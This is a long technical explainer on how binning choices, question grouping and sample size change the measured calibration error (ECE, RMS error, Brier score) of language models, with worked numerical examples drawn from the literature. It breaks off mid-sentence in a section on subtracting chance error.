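# How binning and question grouping change the measured calibration of language models

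## What calibration means and how language models are scored on it

Calibration is the agreement between a predictor's confidence and the share of its predictions that come true. If a weather forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, and rain falls on about thirty of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 30%. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, face the same test: among the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

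$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The condition concerns a population of answers. A single answer at 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and an evaluator can learn almost nothing about calibration from it. The evaluator therefore has to pool answers, and the measured error depends on which answers go together.

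Scoring calibration requires two inputs for each answer, a confidence score and a judgment of correctness (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*). Judging correctness is simple for multiple-choice questions, where the evaluator compares a letter with the answer key. Short written answers need a matching rule or a judge. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used a second language model to check whether each response matched the reference answer. Essays and other open-ended text have no settled definition of either input, so the scores below apply most directly to questions with a checkable answer.

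### Three sources of confidence

Confidence is harder to define than correctness because a language model has no single number for it. One question shows the common sources of such a number: which city is the capital of Australia, (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne or (D) Perth? The figures in this example are invented.

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it answers a multiple-choice question and gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.08 and 0.02. It picks B, and its token confidence is 0.70. If it instead has to write out "Canberra" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, their product is 0.54. Longer answers get lower products because they multiply more probabilities, so evaluators often use the geometric mean instead, which here is about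 0.73. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) used the geometric mean in their study of 80 models, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*.

The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. If the model replies "Canberra, 95%", its stated (or "verbalized") confidence is 0.95. In an early demonstration, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to attach such numbers to its answers to elementary mathematics problems.

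Confidence can also be measured by agreement among samples, which requires neither token probabilities nor a stated number. If an evaluator asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and eight replies say "Canberra", that answer gets a confidence of 0.8. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that this suits commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The evaluator still has to decide how to count the replies. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) applied the method to GPT-4 on problems that can have several correct options, and kept attempts with no usable answer in the denominator. If four attempts end in "AB", no usable answer, "B" and "AC", options A and B each get a confidence of 1/2, C gets 1/4 and D gets 0.

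So one answer can have a confidence of 0.70, 0.95 or 0.80, and such differences occur in practice. In *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check scientific claims. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 23.5 percentage points for stated confidence and 12.9 for a score that combined token probabilities with the consistency of the model's reasons.

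Even when an answer is fixed, its token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five models on four question sets constant and measured their token probabilities in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set when given the bare question, but overconfident in all 20 when given the original prompt. A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete without the source of the confidence and the prompt.

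### The formulas

Let there be $N$ answers, with confidence $p_i$ and correctness $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest summary is the signed overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{Overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i .$$

A negative value is underconfidence. This number can be zero even when a model is far too sure of some answers and far too unsure of others, so evaluators usually compare confidence with accuracy level by level. Few answers share exactly the same token probability, however, and the usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins, each bin counting in proportion to its answers:

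$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| ,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the accuracy in the bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the mean confidence. The root-mean-square (RMS) variant squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2} .$$

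Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never below the ECE. The ECE is never below the absolute value of the overconfidence, and equals it when all answers are in one bin.

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers, so their edges depend on the data. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, argued for equal-mass bins because language-processing models put most of their probabilities near 0 or 1, which leaves the middle equal-width bins nearly empty and their accuracies erratic. In a bin of $\beta$ answers, the standard error of the accuracy is at most $0.5/\sqrt{\beta}$, or about 7 percentage points for 50 answers. Noise of that size also inflates the measured calibration error.

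A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram for GPT-4 in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* lies slightly below the diagonal at high confidence and slightly above it at low and medium confidence, a pattern that a single signed number would obscure. As Guo and colleagues warn, the plain diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may come from only a few answers.

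The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower scores are better. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, its expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Reporting the true probability therefore gives the best expected score, a property that the ECE lacks.

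### Twenty answers by hand

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and states one of three confidences each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

Mean confidence is 13.5/20 = 0.675 and accuracy is 13/20 = 0.65, so overconfidence is 0.025.

With two equal-width bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds the five answers at 0.3, with an accuracy of 0.2 and a gap of 0.1. The upper bin holds fifteen answers with a mean confidence of 0.8. Twelve of them are right, so the accuracy is also 0.8 and the gap is zero. The ECE is (5/20) × 0.1 + (15/20) × 0 = 0.025, and the RMS error is the square root of (5/20) × 0.1², or 0.05.

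With two equal-mass bins, the ten least confident answers have a mean confidence of 0.45 and an accuracy of 0.5, while the ten most confident have a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8. The ECE is (10/20) × 0.05 + (10/20) × 0.1 = 0.075, three times the previous value. With a separate bin for each of the three confidences, it rises to 0.125, although the model and its answers haven't changed. The wide upper bin showed no calibration error only because underconfidence at 0.6 offset overconfidence at 0.9.

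The Brier score does not change with the bins. The squared differences add up to 0.85 for the answers at 0.3, 1.00 for those at 0.6 and 1.70 for those at 0.9. Dividing the total, 3.55, by the 20 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1775.

### Perfect calibration without discrimination

A second model answers the same questions with the same accuracy but states a confidence of 0.65 every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. This is lower than the first model's ECE under every binning above. Yet the second model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

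The Brier score ranks the two models the other way, at 0.2275 for the constant model against 0.1775. Nguyen and O'Connor use a standard decomposition that shows why. With $a_p$ for the accuracy among answers at confidence $p$, and averages over all answers,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{mean of } (p - a_p)^2 \;+\; \text{mean of } a_p(1 - a_p) .$$

The first term, miscalibration, is the square of the RMS error with one bin per confidence level. The second term, refinement, is small when the model's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. The terms are 0.0175 and 0.16 for the first model, and 0 and 0.2275 for the constant model.

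Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a larger version of this comparison, with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. A predictor that always stated the overall average of 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. Its AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.50, the same as random guessing. A predictor that used the difficulty of each question but ignored the answer had almost the same ECE (0.01), even though its Brier score was 0.17 and its AUROC was 0.83. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model that is always wrong has no calibration error because it always states 0% confidence.

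### How the ECE reached language models

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) introduced the name and formula for ECE in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* to evaluate a method of correcting the probabilities of yes-or-no classifiers. They used ten bins and compared the predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases in which "yes" was true. Guo and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks that choose among as many as 1,000 classes, using 15 equal-width bins and only the probability of the chosen class. Their main observation made the measure popular. On a standard set of small images, a modern 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer design, although the modern network was more accurate.

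*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) applied this version, again with equal-width bins, to language models that answer questions. Nguyen and O'Connor had used the RMS variant with equal-mass bins on older language-processing systems. Phan and colleagues adopted an RMS measure for Humanity's Last Exam, where the eight models in their first results had errors between 73% and 89% on stated confidence. Later benchmarks used the same method with different settings. *AssertBench* (2025) sorts answers by confidence and puts 50 in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, sets the bin-size parameter to 40. An RMS error computed this way is a different quantity from an ECE with ten equal-width bins.

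Developers seldom publish calibration results that could serve as a common reference point. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. The earlier GPT-4 report did include some.

### Three pooling decisions

Every study of calibration involves three choices about pooling, whether explicit or not. One is which confidences share a bin, which depends on the number of bins and whether they have equal width or equal mass. The twenty answers above show that this choice can triple an error, but the effect varies. When Kim and Kang switched from ten-bin ECE to other estimators, the difference between stated and token confidence changed by only 0.005 to 0.027, compared with 0.287 when they changed the context of the token probabilities.

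Another choice is which probabilities to count. If the evaluator scores only the chosen answer, the question about Australia yields one pair, 0.70 and right. If every option counts, it yields four: 0.70 and right, then 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, all wrong. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) pools all the options in ten equal-mass bins and notes that other work includes only the top prediction. Evaluators can also score individual tokens. Nguyen and O'Connor scored two systems that label words by part of speech, pooling the probabilities of 47 possible labels for each of 33,306 tokens. One system had the lower error in the pooled data, but when they scored each label separately, that system was significantly better calibrated on only 39 of the 47.

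The remaining decision is which questions to group together when measuring calibration. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the two differed by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects, and the RMS calibration error in elementary mathematics was 19.4%. If confidence and accuracy were each averaged over the whole test before being compared, overconfidence in one subject could offset underconfidence in another.

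## How binning distorts a calibration error, in theory and simulation

Binning changes the ECE because the evaluator adds up signed differences within each bin before taking an absolute value. Let

$$S_m = \sum_{i \in B_m} (p_i - y_i)$$

be the surplus of confidence in bin $B_m$, which is positive if the bin is overconfident and negative if it is underconfident. The size of a bin times its gap is $|S_m|$, so

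$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |S_m| .$$

In the earlier example of twenty answers, the five at 0.3 have a surplus of 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, the five at 0.6 have 3 − 4 = −1, and the ten at 0.9 have 9 − 8 = 1.

### Merging bins never raises the ECE

If an evaluator merges bins $a$ and $b$, the new bin has the surplus $S_a + S_b$. By the triangle inequality,

$$|S_a + S_b| \le |S_a| + |S_b| ,$$

and the other bins stay as they were, so the ECE either falls or stays the same. Merging the answers at 0.6 and 0.9 replaces |−1| + |1| = 2 with 0, which accounts for the drop from 0.125 to 0.025 seen earlier. Repeated merging ends with a single bin, which is why the ECE is never below the absolute value of the overconfidence.

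Going from ten equal-width bins to twenty splits each bin in half, so the ECE on the same answers cannot fall. This guarantee does not extend to going from ten bins to fifteen, because the two sets share only the edges at multiples of 0.2. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 0.68, of which nine are right, and ten at 0.72, of which five are right. Total confidence minus the number of right answers is −2.2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second. Ten bins have an edge at 0.70 that separates the groups, so the ECE is 4.4/20 = 0.22. Fifteen bins put both groups between 0.667 and 0.733, so the ECE is zero. The order reverses if the model gives ten answers at 0.62 with eight right and ten at 0.68 with five right. The ECE is then zero with ten bins and 0.18 with fifteen. An ECE computed with the ten bins of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues can therefore be higher or lower than one computed with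 the fifteen bins of Guo and colleagues.

### When the choice of bins makes no difference

The triangle inequality becomes an equality when the two surpluses have the same sign. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the absolute values have no effect, so the ECE equals the overall overconfidence. This holds for any choice of bins if confidence exceeds accuracy at every confidence level.

For the general case, let $P$ be the total surplus of the overconfident bins and $Q$ the total shortfall of the underconfident ones, each divided by $N$. The ECE is $P + Q$ and the overconfidence is $P - Q$, so

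$$\text{ECE} = |\text{Overconfidence}| + 2\min(P, Q) .$$

Only the second term depends on the bins, and only where the sign of the gap changes. With three bins, the twenty answers have $P$ = 0.075 and $Q$ = 0.05, so the formula gives 0.025 + 0.10 = 0.125, as before.

If a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question of a test and it gets 10% right, its ECE will be near 0.8 with any bins that hold a fair number of answers. The choice of bins matters most for models that are close to calibrated, because the gaps between their confidence and accuracy are small and tend to be a mix of positive and negative.

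Like the ECE, the RMS error never rises when bins merge. But it can fall even when the bins are all overconfident or all underconfident, in which case the ECE stays the same. For example, if two bins of equal size are overconfident by 0.1 and 0.3, merging them leaves the ECE at 0.2 but lowers the RMS error from 0.224 to 0.2.

The role of the gap's sign also makes the ECE easier to estimate than measures based on squared gaps. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that an evaluator can recover the absolute-gap error exactly from a rule that indicates only whether accuracy is above or below confidence for each prediction. A mistake in the rule has an effect proportional to the gap at that point, so it matters little where accuracy and confidence are close.

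### The lower bound for continuous scores

Token probabilities have no natural finest set of bins because almost every answer has its own value. The true error then refers to a calibration curve $c(z)$, the chance that an answer with confidence $z$ is right. With $Z$ for the confidence of a randomly chosen answer and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the population,

$$\text{true ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,|Z - c(Z)| .$$

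Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data a binned error is never above the true one. Their proof extends the merging argument to infinitely many confidence levels. The binned measure averages the signed gaps inside a bin and then takes the absolute value, while the true measure takes absolute values first. By Jensen's inequality, which for absolute values is the triangle inequality applied to averages,

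$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Z - c(Z) \mid Z \in B_m]\,\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|Z - c(Z)| \mid Z \in B_m\bigr] .$$

Multiplying each side by the probability of the bin and summing over bins gives the binned ECE on the left and the true ECE on the right. The proof uses only the convexity of the absolute value. Squaring is also convex, so the proof also covers squared gaps and hence the RMS error. The same argument shows that splitting the bins further brings the lower bound closer to the true error.

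The shortfall can be large. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a simple case in which confidence is 0.25 or 0.75, equally often, and half the outcomes at each level are positive. The true ECE is 0.25, but a single bin gives zero however much data the evaluator collects.

Kumar and colleagues constructed a more extreme case for any set of bins chosen in advance. All confidences lie very close to 0.5. Within a bin whose mean confidence is 0.5, the answers in the lower half of its confidence range are all right and those in the upper half are all wrong. The bin's accuracy is 0.5, so its measured gap is zero. But accuracy at each confidence is either 0 or 1, so the true error is at least 0.49. No real model is likely to have such a curve, but the example shows that a small binned error does not guarantee a small true error.

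### A jump from 0 to almost one half

Another difficulty with computing the ECE without bins is that an arbitrarily small change in confidence can change the result by a large amount. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 500 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its ECE is zero. If its confidence falls to 0.499 on the wrong answers and rises to 0.501 on the right ones, accuracy is 0 at a confidence of 0.499 and 1 at 0.501, so the ECE jumps to 0.499. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-point version of this example to show that the ECE is discontinuous.

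The problem remains when predictions are binned. The measured calibration error is 0.499 with an even number of equal-width bins, because the bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, but it is zero with an odd number, because both groups fall in the middle bin.

The ECE jumps because the tiny shift separates right answers from wrong ones. A shift unrelated to correctness would leave accuracy at 0.5 at both confidence levels and raise the ECE only to 0.001. In the original example, the Brier score falls only from 0.25 to 0.249, but it changes from being entirely refinement to entirely miscalibration.

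Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring a model's distance from calibration instead, which is the smallest average change in its confidences that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every confidence back to 0.5 would calibrate the model. They prove that the distance is at most the binned ECE plus the width of the widest bin. With unlimited data, a ten-bin ECE of 0.03 would therefore guarantee a distance of at most 0.13.

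Whether such jumps affect real measurements is less certain. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) showed that when the number of possible questions is finite, the ECE can jump only if a model gives exactly the same confidence to at least two of them. Such models form a set of measure zero, so a model with randomly varying confidences would almost never be one. They also defined a smoothed ECE, which adds random noise to the model's scores and has no jumps. On three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), it nearly matched the ordinary binned ECE for a variety of networks.

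That agreement is reassuring, but both measures average over neighboring confidences, so neither would detect a calibration curve that oscillates on a finer scale. The measure-zero result also applies better to token probabilities than to stated confidences. A model that states whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so in any test with more than 101 questions, some must share a confidence.

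### The error that chance produces

All the results so far concern fixed data or unlimited data. With a limited sample, even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE. Take a bin of $n$ answers, each with confidence $p$ and a true chance $p$ of being right. The bin's accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If $n$ is not too small, the difference between accuracy and confidence is roughly normal, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Hence

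$$\text{expected gap} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}} .$$

If confidence varies within the bin, the average of $p(1-p)$ over the bin replaces $p(1-p)$. The ECE is a weighted average of the gaps, so its expected value follows from the expected gaps. The table applies the formula to equal-mass bins with $p$ near 0.7. These numbers and the other applications of the formula below are the author's own calculations.

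| Questions | Expected ECE, 10 bins | Expected ECE, 20 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.164 |
| 500 | 0.052 | 0.073 |
| 2,500 | 0.023 | 0.033 |
| 14,000 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

A perfectly calibrated model thus has an ECE of about 0.12 on 100 questions, the approximate size of the smallest MMLU subjects, and 0.01 on 14,000, the approximate size of the whole test. The normal approximation is fairly accurate even with ten answers per bin, where it gives 0.116 and the exact binomial calculation gives 0.112. Halving the chance error takes four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins.

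Chance inflates the ECE less as the true miscalibration grows. With 100 questions in ten bins again and an accuracy of 0.7 throughout, a model whose confidence is 0.75 in every bin has a true error of 0.05 but an expected ECE of 0.122, hardly more than the 0.116 of a perfectly calibrated model. If confidence is 1.0, no bin's accuracy can exceed it, so the expected ECE equals the true error of 0.3. The inflation comes from chance reversing the sign of some bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy, which seldom happens when the true gap is much larger than the noise.

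When gaps are squared, chance adds an expected $p(1-p)/n$ to each bin's squared gap before weighting. Kumar and colleagues point out that these contributions add up across bins, so the bias in the squared error grows in proportion to the number of bins divided by the number of answers. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible in large samples only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

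This condition fails when a benchmark fixes the number of answers per bin, because the number of bins then grows in proportion to the number of answers. AssertBench puts 50 answers in each bin. At an accuracy near 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS error of about 0.065 from chance alone, and adding questions would not reduce it. With TCSAlgBench's 40 answers per bin, the error would be about 0.072.

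Small samples are common in research on language models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's ECE under different limits on the length of its reasoning, with about 40 to 50 usable answers per condition. The mean ECE was 0.050 with a medium limit and 0.044 without reasoning, and the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.049 in the medium condition. The paper treats the two results as indistinguishable. With 45 answers and an accuracy of 0.7, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.055 even with a single bin. With an accuracy of 0.95, the average would be about half that. Neither result is therefore good evidence of miscalibration.

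*The Confidence Trap* (2026) tested how sample size affects ECE on WinoBias, a set of sentences that test for gender bias. It drew 100 random subsets at each of five sizes, from 50 to 500 items, and ECE varied much more among the small subsets. This method understates the noise in the larger subsets because they overlap. The full set has only 771 items, so any two subsets of 500 share at least 229.

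### Why the two biases do not reliably cancel

Binning lowers the measured error and small samples raise it, so one might hope that the two effects offset each other. For bins fixed in advance, the difference between the expected and the true ECE has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{measured ECE}] - \text{binned ECE with unlimited data}}_{\text{never negative}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{binned ECE with unlimited data} - \text{true ECE}}_{\text{never positive}} .$$

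The first part is never negative because noise can only raise the average of an absolute value. It depends on the number of answers per bin and shrinks as the test grows. The second part is never positive, as Kumar and colleagues proved. It depends on how the calibration curve varies within the bins, and more data does not change it.

Three invented models illustrate the problem. Each answers 1,000 questions with an accuracy near 0.7, and its answers fall into ten equal-mass bins. Model B is underconfident by 0.10 on half the answers in every bin and overconfident by 0.10 on the other half.

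| Model | True ECE | Binned ECE, unlimited data | Expected ECE, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: perfectly calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.037 |
| B: gaps of both signs in each bin | 0.10 | 0 | 0.037 |
| C: overconfident by 0.10 everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The measured ECE is too high for A, too low for B and correct for C. Models A and B appear equally calibrated even though their true errors differ by 0.10, and no single correction would fix both.

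The two effects are also hard to tell apart in practice. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with a standard correction and measured its RMS error on 25,000 images. They found an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, which they took as evidence that earlier work had understated calibration errors. But chance error also increases with the number of bins. With 25,000 answers, going from 15 to 100 bins could by itself raise an RMS error of 0.02 to about 0.035. A higher error with finer bins is therefore clear evidence of hidden miscalibration only after correcting for chance. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the error bars were too wide for their ECE results to be conclusive.

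*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a statistical test of calibration. With $N$ answers and $M$ bins, the signal-to-noise ratio is about $N\epsilon^2/\sqrt{2M}$ for a miscalibration of size $\epsilon$ that the bins are fine enough to resolve. Quadrupling the number of bins therefore requires twice as many answers to keep the same power.

### Simulated models with a known error

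An evaluator cannot observe the true calibration error of a real model with continuous scores, but can set it in advance in a simulation. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating bias in calibration error estimation*, fitted a smooth distribution to the confidences of each of ten image classifiers. They then sampled artificial confidences from these distributions, chose a calibration curve, and randomly marked each answer right or wrong with the probability given by the curve. The bias is the average measured error over many such data sets minus the true error. They used the RMS error, so their figures are not directly comparable with an ECE.

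Their first demonstration used a perfectly calibrated model with confidences like those of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaging about 0.98. They generated a million samples of 200 answers each. The true calibration error was therefore zero, but the binned error was systematically large.

A second experiment varied the true error. Accuracy at confidence $c$ was $c^d$, with $d$ between 1 and 10, so $d = 1$ meant perfect calibration and larger values meant more overconfidence. Confidences were either uniform between 0 and 1 or concentrated near 1, and each setting had 1,000 simulated data sets. With equal-width bins, the bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally fell as the true error rose. At 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on the distribution of confidences. At 5,000 answers, a perfectly calibrated model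 could still have a measured error of 2%.

The formula for squared gaps gives similar values. For uniform confidences, $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6, so the RMS error due to chance with 15 equal-width bins and $N$ answers is about $\sqrt{15/(6N)}$. This is 2.2% for 5,000 answers and 11% for 200.

Roelofs and colleagues also asked how often an evaluator would miss real miscalibration, allowing a 5% false alarm rate and using uniformly distributed confidences. The evaluator needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of 2%. With fewer than 500 answers, the evaluator could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

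Adding bins did not always reduce the bias. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size. Equal-mass bins were generally less biased than equal-width bins. For some of the fitted distributions, the equal-width estimate moved further from the true calibration error as the sample grew. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that larger samples put a few answers into low-confidence bins that had been empty, and that these sparse bins give poor estimates.

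The bias can change which recalibration method an evaluator chooses. For three of ten real networks, different methods scored best under the standard 15-bin error and under a proposed alternative that lets the data determine the number of bins. Recalibration changes the distribution of confidences, and therefore the bias, so an evaluator cannot assume that the bias is equal before and after.

This evidence is limited for language models mainly because the distributions came from image classifiers. The fits were also approximate. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, the simulated data had an average binned error of 8.42%, compared with 6.67% for the real outputs.

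### What estimation must assume

Suppose 10,000 answers all have different token probabilities, so each probability has a single outcome, right or wrong. The data are compatible with a perfectly calibrated model, but also with a calibration curve that jumps between 0 and 1 to match every outcome. No method can choose between the two from the data alone. Kumar and colleagues therefore call estimation impossible without assuming that the curve is smooth, which they say evaluators cannot verify in practice.

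A common form of the assumption is that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes by at most $L$ times the change in confidence. If the gap keeps the same sign throughout a bin of width $w$, binning doesn't change the measured error for that bin. If the gap crosses zero, its size cannot exceed $Lw$ anywhere in the bin, so binning understates the error by at most $Lw$. With $L = 1$, ten equal-width bins understate the true ECE by at most 0.1, and twenty by at most 0.05.

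The assumption also suggests how many bins to use. With $M$ equal-width bins, the possible loss from binning is proportional to $1/M$, while the chance error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M/N}$. The two are of equal order when $M$ is proportional to $N^{1/3}$. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the total bias for both equal-width and equal-mass bins. The optimal number of bins they derived from these bounds also grows as $N^{1/3}$. If the constant of proportionality were 1, that would be about 5 bins for 100 answers, 10 for 1,000 and 24 for 14,000, but the actual constant depends on the unknown smoothness of the curve. Whatever the constant, halving the combined error takes eight times as many answers.

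The ordinary binned error can be unreliable even when the calibration curve is smooth. *T-Cal* (2022), which develops a calibration test for continuous scores, assumes a version of this smoothness condition. It gives an example of a smooth but miscalibrated curve on which a test based on the uncorrected squared error performs poorly, even with the number of bins that is optimal for a test that subtracts the chance error.

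The evaluator can avoid this assumption for stated confidences and agreement among samples by giving each value its own bin. Ten samples per question, for example, allow only eleven confidence levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Errors at different confidence levels then cannot cancel, and only the chance error remains. With 1,000 questions spread evenly over the eleven levels, the chance error would be at most about 0.04.

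## Estimators that depend less on the bins

Several estimators replace the choice of bins with an assumption about the model, usually that its accuracy changes smoothly with confidence or never falls as confidence rises. An invented example of twelve answers, ordered by confidence and marked 1 if right and 0 if wrong, shows how much these estimators' results can differ.

| Confidence | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
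|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

| Estimator | Result |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.267 |
| ECE, two equal-mass bins | 0.112 |
| ECE, three bins chosen by the monotone sweep | 0.148 |
| Mean gap from the isotonic curve | 0.152 |
| Range of cumulative differences | 0.141 |
| Debiased squared error, three equal-mass bins | −0.034 |

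Twelve answers are far too few to measure calibration, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. The first result is the highest because each of its six occupied bins holds only two answers, so chance inflates the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

### Letting the data set the bins

In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) introduced adaptive calibration error, which uses equal-mass bins and averages errors computed separately for each class. To test whether the number of bins changes which recalibration method looks best, they recalibrated an image classifier in several ways and ranked the methods by measured error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average correlation between rankings was 0.59 for measures with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

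A stable ranking can still be wrong, and rankings also depend on other choices. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods under 32 variants of the calibration error, and six of the eight came first under at least one variant. Equal-mass bins generally had lower bias in simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, which is better evidence for using them than a stable ranking.

The evaluator still has to choose the number of bins and assume that the gap between confidence and accuracy keeps the same sign within each one. That assumption is doubtful where answers are sparse, because an equal-mass bin there must span a wide range of confidences to include enough answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers have confidences above 0.95 and the other 100 are spread between 0.3 and 0.95. With ten bins, the lowest covers that whole range, so underconfidence at 0.4 can offset overconfidence at 0.8.

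The monotone sweep, which Roelofs and colleagues proposed, also chooses the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, then keeps the previous number. For the twelve answers, two bins have accuracies of 1/2 and 2/3, and three have 1/4, 3/4 and 3/4. Four bins have 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1, which is a fall from the second bin to the third, so the sweep returns three. The original version uses the RMS error, which here is 0.167. The table uses absolute gaps to make the results comparable.

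The sweep assumes that more confident answers are at least as likely to be right as less confident ones. Roelofs and colleagues justify this with a result about classifiers trained by maximum likelihood. With unlimited data, such a classifier should have a convex ROC curve, which plots the fraction of right answers that fall above each confidence threshold against the fraction of wrong answers that do. Convexity implies that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. This argument partly supports the assumption for the token probabilities of a model trained only to predict text, but it does not directly cover stated confidences or models later trained by reinforcement learning.

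If the assumption is badly wrong, the sweep can hide miscalibration. When the more confident half of the answers is less accurate than the other half, the sweep stops at once and returns a single bin. The result is then the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, which can be zero even though the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

### Subtracting the chance error

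Another remedy keeps the bins but removes the part of the error that chance produces. Take a bin of $n$ answers with confidence $c$ and a true chance $q$ of being right, and let $a$ be the observed accuracy. The average squared gap is

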